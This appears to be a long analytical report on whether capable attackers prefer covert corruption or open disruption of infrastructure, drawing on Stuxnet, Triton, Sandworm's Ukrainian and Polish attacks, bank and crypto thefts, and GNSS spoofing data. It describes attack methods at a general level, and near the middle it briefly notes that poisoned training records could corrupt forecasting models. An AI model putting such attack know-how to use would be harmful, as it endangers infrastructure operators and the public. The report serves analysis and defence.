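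People disagree more sharply about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. US officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics, including the nuclear policy researcher Ivanka Barzashka in 2013, replied that Iran's production of enriched uranium kept growing over the period. Both could be right if production would have grown faster without Stuxnet, but nobody can verify that. Stuxnet is known to have broken a large number of centrifuges, but the delay may have been short.

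Some of the harm continued after discovery. Zero Day reports that Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment and came to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. The disclosure of fast16 could have a similar effect, which is the most reasonable part of Antiy's complaint about psychological warfare. This effect also complicates the case for secrecy, because some of the damage from covert corruption begins only when the victim finds out.

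### Safety controllers and an accidental shutdown

Large chemical plants have safety controllers, separate from the ordinary control system, that automatically shut the plant down if the pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. In 2017 intruders altered the code in at least six of these controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Investigators named the intruders' software Triton, after the Triconex controllers it attacked.

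Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the timeline from public reports. By May 2017 the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall, and they reached the engineers' workstations before the end of the month. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Engineers from Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, and production resumed after a week.

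The intruders had two more months before six controllers shut the plant down on the evening of 4 August, after the code running on their backup processors failed to match. The staff had seen nothing unusual on their screens. This time investigators found the altered code, about three months after the break-in.

The first shutdown shows that an outage can be hard to recognise as an attack. Everyone at the refinery knew that it had stopped, but nobody realised that intruders were responsible. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 traces that the intruders left before the August shutdown and judged that staff were more likely to notice 14 of them. The laboratory had the benefit of hindsight, whereas the engineers in June had a plausible mechanical explanation and no reason to search for an intruder.

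The August shutdown lasted ten days and did no physical damage. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, but that seems too low for a complete shutdown. E&E News reports that the company sold more than $9 billion of products a year, so $938,000 is less than an hour of average sales.

People involved in the investigation told E&E News that the intruders had not meant to shut the plant down. They apparently wanted to keep their access and wait. When the company changed its passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders replaced the phone numbers on file so that the codes came to them. The security company FireEye, which helped clean up the network, said the activity looked like a state "preparing for an attack".

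It is unknown what kind of attack the intruders intended. Someone who has disabled a plant's safety controllers can drive the process into a dangerous state with nothing to stop it. Analysts at the security company Dragos thought this could have caused major damage and deaths. FireEye had high confidence that the intrusion was linked to a state-owned research institute in Moscow, but no specific evidence that the institute had built the Triton malware. Russia was on fairly good terms with Saudi Arabia at the time, and some observers wondered whether the refinery was only a place to practise.

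Triton is clearly an integrity attack, because the controllers kept running on altered code. It is much weaker evidence that the attackers preferred covert corruption. They could evidently shut the plant down, since they did so twice by mistake. They seem to have regarded both shutdowns as failures, but they may have been hiding so that they could cause an explosion later, which would have been highly visible. Their restraint shows only that they didn't want an outage that summer.

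### Thefts that needed a few hours

Thieves also falsify records and screens, but they usually need the deception to last only until the money has moved. In February 2016, intruders in the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, used its connection to the SWIFT payment system to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 false payment orders totaling about $951 million. The New York bank carried out five, worth $101 million. A bank in Sri Lanka stopped $20 million of that, and the other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

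The thieves had to keep staff in Dhaka from seeing the orders. Their software deleted records of the transfers from the bank's database and interfered with the printer that made paper copies of the confirmations. Employees found the printer broken on a Friday and got it working the next day, when it printed questions from New York about the payments. By then the New York bank had closed for the weekend, and the following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. Because the thieves had chosen their dates well, a deception that lasted less than two days gave them about four days to collect the money. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer and accused him of working for his government.

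In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several Bybit staff had to approve any transfer from the wallet that held the money, and they did so through a web page run by another company, Safe. The thieves broke into the computer of a Safe developer and altered the code behind the page. The staff saw a routine transfer on their screens, but they were approving a change to the wallet's program that handed control to the thieves.

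Like fast16, the altered page affected only its intended target. It worked normally for Safe's other customers. The thieves put it in place only two days before the theft and restored the original code within minutes afterward. Bybit discovered the loss the same day, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week.

An outage would not have moved any money, so open disruption was not a real alternative in either theft. The thefts therefore show that capable attackers can falsify financial records and displays when they need to, but not what they would choose if an outage served them equally well. They also show that such an operation requires little secrecy at the end, even though the intruders in Dhaka had spent about a year inside the bank's network before they sent the orders.

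### Silenced alarms in an open conflict

Attackers in a recent campaign use false data and openly aim to disrupt. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning that six other US agencies signed, describes attacks on small industrial computers in water, energy and local government systems. The agencies say the attacks recently escalated, probably in response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

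The attackers copied the program from a controller, changed it and loaded it back. At one site they kept the instructions that ran the equipment and added others that overrode its safe operating limits. They also falsified operators' displays and switched off alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning anyone. In a few cases, victims suffered interruptions and lost money.

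Most of these are integrity attacks, but the agencies believe the aim was to cause disruption in the United States. The attackers falsified displays and removed alarms to keep anyone from stepping in before the damage was done.

The method also took much less preparation than Stuxnet. The attackers looked for controllers that their owners had connected directly to the internet and reprogrammed them with the manufacturers' own software. They seem to have attacked whichever targets they found. These attacks are consistent with the theoretical prediction that covert corruption should be rare in wartime when the target takes long study. They also show that an attacker can quickly falsify the display of an exposed controller, so an altered reading alone doesn't indicate an especially capable adversary.

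### What the attackers gained from secrecy

Each successful deception depended on the victim continuing to do something. Iran's operators had to keep running the centrifuges, Bybit's staff had to approve the transfer, and the engineers whom fast16 targeted would have had to keep believing that their computers calculated correctly. An obvious outage would have interrupted the activity that the attacker was exploiting. Skill made these attacks possible, but the attackers chose covert corruption because the victim's continued trust was more useful to them than a stopped machine.

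These cases give only limited support to the claim that capable adversaries choose integrity attacks more often than availability attacks. The thieves could not have achieved their goal through disruption, and Triton's purpose is unknown. That leaves Stuxnet and fast16 as the clear examples of attackers who could have stopped a system but chose to corrupt it. If the usual inferences about fast16 are correct, both came from the United States or its allies at about the same time, and both aimed to slow Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war. They may reflect the preference of one group of governments facing an unusual problem. Other cases may exist that nobody has found.

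None of these attacks targeted a learned model. The centrifuge controllers, safety systems, payment software and simulation programs all followed rules that programmers had written. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state corrupting a deployed AI system that a power grid, financial market or supply chain relied on. The closest reported cases involve chatbots that repeated false stories from a network of pro-Russian websites. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, and nobody was using the chatbots to run infrastructure.

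Fast16 is the closest precedent, because its makers corrupted a prediction that people used to make decisions, much as an attacker might corrupt a demand forecast. They needed separate code patterns for each build of the simulation programs and had to add more when the engineers changed versions. An attacker who altered a forecasting model's file would face a similar problem every time the utility replaced the model. Poisoned training records would avoid some of that work, because each new model would also learn from them.

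## Case histories: open disruption by capable states

Stuxnet's makers used long-term, secret access to make machines fail while hiding the cause. Russian military hackers gained comparable access to Ukraine's power companies and used it to turn off the electricity.

### Ukraine's power grid in 2015

The hackers belonged to Sandworm, a group that researchers attribute to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Maschmeyer, who interviewed security experts in Ukraine, dates the start of the operation to 12 May 2014, when the group sent energy company employees an infected attachment about the Ukrainian railways. After somebody opened it, the hackers needed another five months to reach the control systems and fourteen more to learn how to operate them.

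On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, the attackers took over the operators' controls at three regional power companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 30 substations. They flooded the companies' phone lines with calls, and 90 minutes later they tried to erase the computers that staff needed to restore service. More than 225,000 customers lost power, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert. Maschmeyer puts the figure at 230,000 people, under 1% of the population, but the true number was probably higher because one customer is often a whole household.

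Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, report in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that it affected more than 50 substations and left the companies without automation for almost a year. They describe a second stage in which the hackers corrupted the built-in software of some devices, destroyed workstations and cut the operators' communications. The software corruption belongs with the availability attacks rather than the integrity attacks because it stopped the devices from working.

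The 2015 blackout in Ukraine is close to an ideal test of what an attacker prefers. The hackers had more than a year inside the control systems, long enough to consider feeding operators false readings, and they spent it learning how to cut the power. They don't seem to have been in a hurry, and Maschmeyer found no link to any military or diplomatic event at the time. Some analysts suspect retaliation for the sabotage of power lines into Crimea in November 2015, but the hackers had already been at work for 18 months by then, so retaliation could explain little beyond the date of the blackout.

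They weren't especially well hidden, either. All three companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier, and none of them acted on it.

### A blackout that may have been bait

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, Sandworm cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv. The attack interrupted 203 megawatts of supply, which Maschmeyer equates to the consumption of about 600,000 average Ukrainian households. The grid company restored power by hand in 75 minutes. Maschmeyer puts the preparation at 31 months, but that count starts with the same emails as the first attack, and the additional work for this one took about a year.

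The attackers spent much of that year building software that researchers call Crashoverride or Industroyer. The 2015 attack had taken 20 people 45 minutes of manual work, according to Lee and Conway, and the new software could do the same job in 45 seconds.

Joe Slowik, then a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the blackout was only the first step. The software also contained a tool for disabling protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when too much current flows through it. Slowik reconstructed the plan as follows:

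1. Open the breakers, so that customers lose power.
2. Wipe the control computers, so that staff can't see the state of the substation or operate it remotely.
3. Disable the relays.
4. Wait for staff to rush out and restore the power by hand, onto a line that no longer has any protection.

A surge at that moment could have damaged equipment that takes months to replace. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that the plan failed because the relay tool contained errors and the hackers had compromised fewer control systems than they intended. According to Maschmeyer, one error was that the hackers hadn't realised the equipment reversed network addresses when it carried out commands, so their commands had no effect.

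The relay tool certainly existed, but Slowik inferred its purpose from the order of the steps. He also doubted that disabling the relays would have been enough, since a transmission network has other safeguards.

If Slowik is right, the 2016 attack was a mixed case, though not quite in the sense that matters here. In a talk that The CyberWire (2019) covered, he grouped it with Stuxnet and Triton as attacks on "process integrity", meaning the operators' ability to control a process, including the ability to stop it safely. Data integrity is a narrower idea. A disabled relay doesn't send anyone a false reading, so disabling one is an availability attack, and the staff would have acted on incomplete information, not false information. The plan resembles Stuxnet in that the victims would have done the damage themselves. The hackers needed to hide the state of a few relays for an hour or so, behind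 an outage that everyone in the area could see.

### NotPetya and the accounting software

Sandworm's most destructive operation took only six months to prepare. In 2017 the group broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular with Ukrainian businesses, and hid malware in a routine software update. On 27 June the malware, known as NotPetya, spread through the customers' networks and destroyed the data on their computers. It displayed a ransom demand, but no decryption key existed. A Ukrainian security expert whom Maschmeyer interviewed estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It also reached 65 countries, including Russia, where its victims included the state oil company Rosneft.

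The hackers behind NotPetya used an integrity attack on the update to cause an outage, which makes it stronger evidence of preference than the grid attacks. They could send altered code to every user of an accounting program, so they could have altered the accounting instead of wiping the computers. Slightly wrong tax calculations across thousands of businesses might have gone unnoticed for months, much as fast16's makers hoped that engineers would trust wrong simulation results.

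According to Maschmeyer, NotPetya reduced Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5%. Ukraine's GDP was roughly $110 billion that year, so the loss was about $550 million. In *Cyber, MacGyver, and the Limits of Covert Power*, Martin (2024) cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage worldwide. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that most of the cost fell outside Ukraine, the country Russia was trying to weaken.

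Maschmeyer argues that the hackers lost control of the malware and never intended this scale. The United States imposed sanctions and later indicted six GRU officers. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he separates an operation's impact from its value to the attacker, and NotPetya is his main example of a large impact with a much smaller value. (Others have read the spillover as a deliberate warning to foreign companies in Ukraine. There is little evidence for that either way.)

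### Viasat on the morning of the invasion

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, attackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine by overwriting part of their memory. The modems used a network belonging to the American company Viasat, and tens of thousands of its customers elsewhere in Europe also lost their connections. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

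Here the attacker needed Ukrainian communications to fail at a particular hour, so an outage was the obvious choice. It is less clear whether the outage helped the invasion. According to Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, senior Ukrainian officials assured Maschmeyer that commanders who relied on the network had other ways to communicate. Other experts dispute this and think the attack had a significant effect.

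Martin also notes that the hackers behind the 2015 and 2016 blackouts tried and failed to repeat them on a much shorter schedule after the invasion. At least one later attempt seems to have worked. The security company Mandiant reported in 2023 that Sandworm had tripped a substation's breakers in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes, after perhaps three months of access to the control system.

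### What five operations achieved

Maschmeyer's study covers the three Sandworm operations of 2015 to 2017 already described, a 2014 attack on Ukraine's election commission that was most likely also by the GRU, and BadRabbit, a more tightly controlled successor to NotPetya. He judged each by whether it advanced Russia's goals or shifted the balance of power.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery | Strategic value |
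|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disabled computers days before a presidential election | Within 20 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to about 230,000 people | 6 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut 203 megawatts near Kyiv | 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Data lost for good | Significant |
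| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted data at about 200 targets, most of them in Russia | Reversible | Negligible |

The pattern broadly fits the trilemma, since the quick operations were poorly controlled and the ambitious ones were slow. It also bears on the payoff claim, because disruption gained Russia very little in four of the five cases and brought sanctions in the fifth. But the study includes no covert corruption for comparison, so it can't show that Russia would have gained more by falsifying data. Stuxnet's benefit to the United States is also disputed.

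The study also cannot show how often Russian hackers choose disruption, because Maschmeyer picked the five operations for being disruptive. A secret campaign to falsify Ukrainian records would not be in the sample, even if it had run throughout the period studied.

The 2014 operation did include some falsification. Nikolay Koval, who led Ukraine's computer emergency team at the time, has written that the attackers put a false result on the election commission's website, naming a far-right candidate as the winner, and that Russian television broadcast it. This was an integrity attack meant for an audience, as the actual count was certain to disprove the false result.

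Some analysts have suggested that the grid attacks were experiments, which would explain their small effects. Maschmeyer objects that nobody spends years on a weapon and then exposes it just to see if it works, and that Sandworm hadn't used the 2016 tools again. The second point is outdated, because Ukrainian officials and the security company ESET found a new version of one of those tools, Industroyer, at a Ukrainian energy company in April 2022. The first point still seems right, though an attack can have more than one purpose.

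### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, calls the attacks "purely destructive" and compares them to arson.

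At most of the wind and solar farms, the hackers attacked the controllers that report a substation's condition to the grid company and carry its commands back. On one common model, they installed firmware (the device's built-in software) in which an invalid instruction replaced 240 bytes at the starting point, so the controllers restarted over and over. On another model, they deleted every file. The grid company lost contact with the farms, but they kept producing electricity.

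An attacker who can replace a controller's firmware could in principle install working firmware that sends false readings. That takes far more engineering than breaking the device, and nobody knows whether these hackers could have done it. They had at least some time to prepare. At the large heat and power plant, CERT Polska found intruders stealing passwords and examining industrial systems between March and July 2025, although it couldn't confirm that the intruders were the same hackers. When the hackers tried to erase the plant's computers, security software blocked them.

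A second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the hackers got from a wind farm into a private mobile network that grid companies use, and from there into the plant. They explored it for a week. Then they switched its controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Before leaving, they opened the plant's monitoring page, probably to see what they had done.

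Operators recovered quickly enough that no customer lost heat or power. Contractors were working at the plant that day, so the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. The company reported the shutdown only for information, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to establish what had happened. Engineers at the Saudi refinery had similarly misdiagnosed a shutdown in June 2017.

Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a serious blackout. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing one for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's analysis found that losing all 30 targeted wind and solar farms at once would not have destabilised the grid. The attacks probably endangered heating more than electricity.

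Russia has officially been held responsible, but identifying the agency took longer. CERT Polska matched the attackers' infrastructure to a group linked to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and noted that nobody had publicly tied that group to destructive attacks before. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Center 16 and imposed sanctions, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska's follow-up does not attribute the attack on the smaller plant.

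A language model probably wrote much of the file-destroying script that the hackers used at the manufacturing company. The script skipped parts of each file, apparently to save time, but it ran more slowly than overwriting the whole file would have.

### Volt Typhoon and access kept in reserve

In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war with the United States, partly because many of its targets had little intelligence value. China denies any involvement.

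Volt Typhoon is hard to detect because it uses tools already present in the victim's systems, so its activity looks like an administrator's. This secrecy is not evidence that capable attackers favour covert corruption, because it protects the group's access and not the intended effect. If the agencies are right, the group is hiding so that it can one day cause obvious outages. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, it is holding back an openly disruptive attack until the stakes are high enough.

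That remains a judgement about intent. Nobody has seen Volt Typhoon cut off a service, and the group could instead use the same access to falsify data. Maschmeyer thinks a confrontation between nuclear powers is one of the few settings where cyber operations might matter strategically, because open force is so dangerous there and a losing government will accept less control over the results. Even then, he expects only marginal gains.

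Attackers may also find it easier to strike many sites at once than they did in 2015. Lee and Conway describe Pipedream, a set of tools that investigators found before anyone had used it, as the first that could disrupt or destroy equipment across many industries. Hackers used to have to study each site because sites differed so much, but standard equipment has reduced those differences. Pipedream's makers could reuse their knowledge of how to stop a common controller, but it is harder to reuse knowledge of which false reading would mislead a particular plant's staff.

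### Caracas and the war with Iran

Much of Caracas went dark on 3 January 2026 as US forces moved in to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said afterwards that the lights were largely off because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command was among the organisations that helped clear a path for the aircraft. The US government has thus confirmed a cyber role in the operation and strongly hinted at one in the blackout. *The New York Times* reported later that month, citing unnamed officials, that a cyberattack had turned off the power.

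If the report is accurate, the case is important to the claim because the attacker was one of the governments behind Stuxnet. That government would have chosen covert corruption to slow a nuclear programme over several years, and a blackout to help helicopters reach a city on a particular night.

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 produced a less clear-cut example, because the attackers who reprogrammed American industrial controllers used false displays to cause disruption. The FBI and its partner agencies confirm the tampering, but that disruption was the motive is their assessment.

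### Whether disruption waited for a crisis

The theory predicted that capable states would turn to open disruption in wars and crises, when they are short of time. Viasat and the October 2022 blackout fit this well, and so does Caracas if the reporting is right. Volt Typhoon seems to fit too, though this is harder to judge because the attack hasn't happened.

The earlier Ukrainian cases fit the theory badly. Russia and Ukraine were fighting in the Donbas throughout, but Maschmeyer found no battle or deadline that Sandworm's operations served. The Polish case fits even less well, because Russia wasn't at war with Poland. Long preparation also doesn't reliably lead to subtle attacks. The hackers in Poland had access to the smaller plant for at least several days and probably to the larger one for months, and they used it to break things.

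One explanation is that Russia wanted people to notice. A Ukrainian official told Maschmeyer that the 2016 blackout, a few days before Christmas, was probably meant to cause distress, and the timing of the attack in Poland would suit the same purpose.

The other explanation is that covert corruption was too difficult. The attackers made many mistakes in these operations. The 2014 hackers overlooked the election commission's backups, the 2016 hackers sent commands to the wrong addresses, and the hackers in Poland tried to reach some of the plant's motor drives through the wrong port. Attackers who struggle to shut equipment down are unlikely to manage the much harder job of making it malfunction for months without being noticed. If so, several of these cases are weaker evidence of preference than they first appear, because the attackers had only one workable option.

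Lack of ability can't explain why Sandworm chose open destruction in NotPetya. The group spread the malware through an accounting program whose behavior on customers' computers it already controlled, and it could easily have changed a few of the program's calculations instead. At least for Sandworm, the record contradicts the claim that skilled attackers prefer to corrupt data quietly.

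## Field measurements: jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Armed forces interfere with satellite navigation every day, and thousands of aircraft and ships broadcast data that show the effects. This provides many more cases to study than the handful that Sandworm and similar groups have left over a decade. Jamming, an availability attack, drowns the satellite signals in noise so that receivers get no position or time. Spoofing, an integrity attack, sends counterfeit signals so that receivers report a false position or time. The same forces often use both, so their choices can show which they prefer.

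### How a receiver finds its position and the time

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) include the American GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when its signal left. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. But the receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, which makes every distance wrong by the same amount. For satellite i:

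ρᵢ = dᵢ + cb

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, dᵢ the true distance, c the speed of light and b the error in the receiver's clock. The receiver must solve for its three coordinates and b, so it needs at least four satellites. The solution gives it the exact time as well as its position. Tiny timing errors matter, since light travels 300 metres in a microsecond.

Satellite navigation signals are weaker than background radio noise by the time they reach the ground, so a strong transmitter can easily overpower them. The transmitter can reach aircraft at cruising altitude from up to about 300 miles away, according to *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025).

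A jammed receiver reports that it has no position, so an airliner's crew can fall back on radio beacons and on inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own movements but become less accurate over time. A spoofed receiver reports whatever position the counterfeit signals describe. If it receives signals from more satellites than it needs to calculate a position, it can check whether the measured distances to them agree, much as grid software checks its meters, but counterfeit signals that agree on one false position will pass this check.

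Spoofing often starts with jamming. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told Yachting Monthly that high-powered noise first makes receivers lose the real satellite signals. The receivers then search for anything that resembles a satellite signal and lock on to the counterfeit, which is stronger than the noise.

### What aircraft and ships give away

Airliners broadcast their position twice a second through ADS-B, and large ships broadcast theirs through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Most aircraft broadcast the position from GPS alone, even if their navigation computers have rejected it. A false position can therefore appear in the broadcasts even when the pilots' displays are correct.

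Felux and colleagues collected these broadcasts from a volunteer network of more than 7,000 ground receivers. To detect jamming, they used a quality score from 0 to 11 that each aircraft sends with its position. For each area and hour, they compared the number of flights scoring below 4 with the number scoring above 6. To detect spoofing, they looked for sudden jumps, unrealistic speeds and inconsistent altitudes, and kept only the false locations that several aircraft reported.

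*Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, a Stanford study by Lo, Liu and colleagues, describes another possible test, which compares an aircraft's GPS altitude with the altitude it measures from air pressure. A radio signal can't change air pressure, so if the two altitudes suddenly diverge, the GPS signal may be counterfeit.

A jump in a ship's reported position doesn't prove spoofing, though. In January 2026, at least seven ships near Los Angeles seemed to jump around, and one appeared to exceed 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, conclude that the most likely cause was a scheduled American GPS test. Lo and colleagues found a ship near the Polish port of Gdynia that apparently lost its signal, kept reporting estimated positions, and then jumped to its place in port, which was probably a sign of jamming.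 *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) reduces false alarms by keeping only events in which several ships jump between the same areas, but some still recur.

### False tracks that fit drones

Lo and colleagues found that spoofed aircraft usually seemed to fly in circles or other simple shapes, and that these varied by region.

| Region | Width of the false track | Speed along it | Likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
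| Russia | 2 to 11 km | About 200 km/h near Smolensk | Cruise missiles or fixed-wing drones |
| India–Pakistan border | 300 to 380 m | About 110 km/h | Small military drones |
| Myanmar | 60 to 400 m | About 70 km/h on the widest | Small commercial drones |

An airliner cruises at about 900 km/h, so none of these tracks would convincingly imitate one. The Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone, cruises at about 185 km/h, close to the Smolensk figure. However, the paper also gives the Smolensk speed as 200 knots (370 km/h), a much worse match. The difference in size between the Russian tracks and the others doesn't depend on the Smolensk speed.

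Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, has a simpler explanation for the circles. He suspects that they are the default setting on some cheap spoofing devices, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. If so, the shape reveals little about the target. The size and speed are better evidence, because they differ between regions roughly as local drones do.

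The operators seem to care little about other users. In Myanmar, the spoofing continued during and after the March 2025 earthquake, when international rescue teams needed satellite navigation.

### Counting flights and regions

Felux and colleagues report that widespread spoofing of civil aircraft began in autumn 2023, whereas jamming had been common for almost two decades. From about May 2024, spoofing affected between 1,000 and 1,500 flights a day worldwide. Around September the number fell below 500, mainly because spoofing declined in the Middle East and over the Black Sea. The Middle Eastern transmitter, which had been running almost all day, began to operate for shorter periods.

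These numbers depend on air traffic as well as on what the attackers do. One transmitter beside a busy route can affect hundreds of flights, but several in a region with no air traffic go unrecorded. Lo and colleagues found that spoofing on the India–Pakistan border appeared to stop in late April and early May 2025, during air combat between the two countries. This was probably because airliners were avoiding the area and so weren't there to report it.

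Felux and colleagues observed a rarely seen switch from jamming to spoofing at the Korean border in 2024. They detected jamming from 28 May, when North Korea began sending balloons full of rubbish across the border, and spoofing from 30 May to 2 June. Both resumed in November. Whoever ran the transmitters could evidently use either method and didn't settle on one.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes a list of the airspace regions most affected by interference and marks those with signs of spoofing. It marked 6 of 43 regions in the week to 25 November 2026 and 10 of 49 over 30 days. On these counts, jamming was much more widespread than spoofing, but the true share of regions with spoofing is probably higher. The list is organised around low quality scores, which are mainly a sign of jamming, and EASA marks none of the Russian regions, where Lo and colleagues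 found several kinds of spoofing in 2025.

Airlines' reports are likely to err in the other direction, exaggerating how often attackers spoof rather than jam. EASA's guidance lets airlines skip reports of jamming that didn't affect safety but asks them to report every spoofing event, because investigators still learn something new from spoofing. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a manager at Honeywell, which sells protective equipment, cites 6,000 spoofing events reported to EASA in 2024 and says the real number is thought to be 50 times higher. That would be about 820 a day, which is plausible given what Felux and colleagues measured.

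The airline association IATA reports a 67% rise in interference incidents and a 193% increase between 2023 and 2025, according to RTÉ's *Why planes are getting 'lost' due to GPS spoofing and jamming*. These figures combine jamming and spoofing, so they don't show which one attackers are choosing.

### Kaliningrad adds spoofing to jamming

The best record of a change from jamming to spoofing comes from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Lo and colleagues describe occasional jamming that began in 2022 or 2023 and grew powerful enough to reach aircraft about 250 km away. Regular spoofing began around 9 November 2024. Felux and colleagues identified more than 3,000 flights affected by the spoofing, as many as 150 of them on 30 December.

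They also estimated where the spoofer was. Aircraft at the same altitude should come within its reach at about the same distance, so their last true positions should lie on a circle around it. They fitted a circle to 284 such positions, which gave a radius of 220 km and a centre in Kaliningrad.

Most of the available evidence suggests that the operators kept jamming after they started spoofing. Some aircraft lost their position, then appeared to jump to Kaliningrad, then lost the false position too before recovering the true one.

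Between June and October 2025, the company GPSPatron and Gdynia Maritime University carried a detector on a research vessel (Maritime Executive, 2025). In late June and July, satellite positioning was unavailable off Gdańsk about 17% of the time. Farther from port, they also found strong spoofing. Imitating every satellite system on every frequency is complex and expensive, so attackers usually spoof GPS and jam the others, which leaves the receiver with nothing to compare the false GPS position with.

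The same combination worked in the simulated chemical reactor, where falsifying one sensor and cutting off another did more than either attack alone. A capable attacker doesn't always have to choose between the two methods, because an availability attack can hide an integrity attack.

The Baltic operators' transmitters switched on and off together, but some partly jammed the network's own counterfeit signal. That would be a strange mistake if the operators mainly wanted receivers to accept a false position, and it matters much less if they wanted navigation to fail.

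### The Gulf in 2026

Spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz began more than a year before the war with Iran. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, examined broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They found 31 areas with persistent anomalies, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. Hormuz was among the places where they detected it.

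On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 ships in the region, according to the shipping intelligence company Windward, cited by Hunt in *GPS jamming is emerging as an increasingly prevalent — and troubling — weapon*. A second company, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted only 276 cargo ships that day. By 3 March it had recorded 1,735 interference events, each lasting three or four hours, on 655 ships, according to *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf*, published by Lloyd's List. That is an average of eight to eleven hours of disruption per ship.

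The gap between the two companies' figures for the first day suggests that they used different definitions. Neither set of figures separates jamming from spoofing, and press reports often use "jamming" for both. Lloyd's List refers to "GNSS‑jamming incidents" but explains that the ships' receivers had locked on to false signals.

By August, reports of interference were below their March peak, and UKMTO, the British office that relays warnings to merchant ships, considered physical attacks the greater concern in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026). But on 12 November JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for shipping, said that navigation interference in the Gulf had increased. Five days later, Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reported that interference was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day. Only a few dozen ships a day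 were crossing the strait at the time, so most of the affected ships must have been at anchor or elsewhere in the region.

Experts disagree about who was responsible. Humphreys told Scientific American that he was "quite certain" the Iranians were spoofing ships in the strait. Faragher thought in early March that the most likely source of the new interference was neighbouring countries trying to stop Iranian strikes, though he also thought Iran was trying to deny use of the strait. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* likewise suggests that Gulf states may have directed interference at their own shores to divert Iranian-built drones. If both sides were spoofing, a shared military problem explains the choice of method better than any one government's preference for deception.

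### A tanker called Line Breaker

An Iranian supertanker that probably doesn't exist appeared on some ship-tracking websites on 22 November 2026, apparently setting out from the Gulf. By the next day the ship, named *Khat Shekan* ("Line Breaker"), seemed to have passed the US naval blockade, which no Iranian tanker had done since July. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship had no international registration number or earlier voyages, and that several other tracking services had no record of it.

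Someone can create such a ship just by getting invented AIS messages into the tracking data, without sending false satellite signals. Analysts thought Tehran might be showing how much confusion it could still cause. If they are right, the attacker wanted people to notice this integrity attack, and its exposure within a day may have helped spread Tehran's message.

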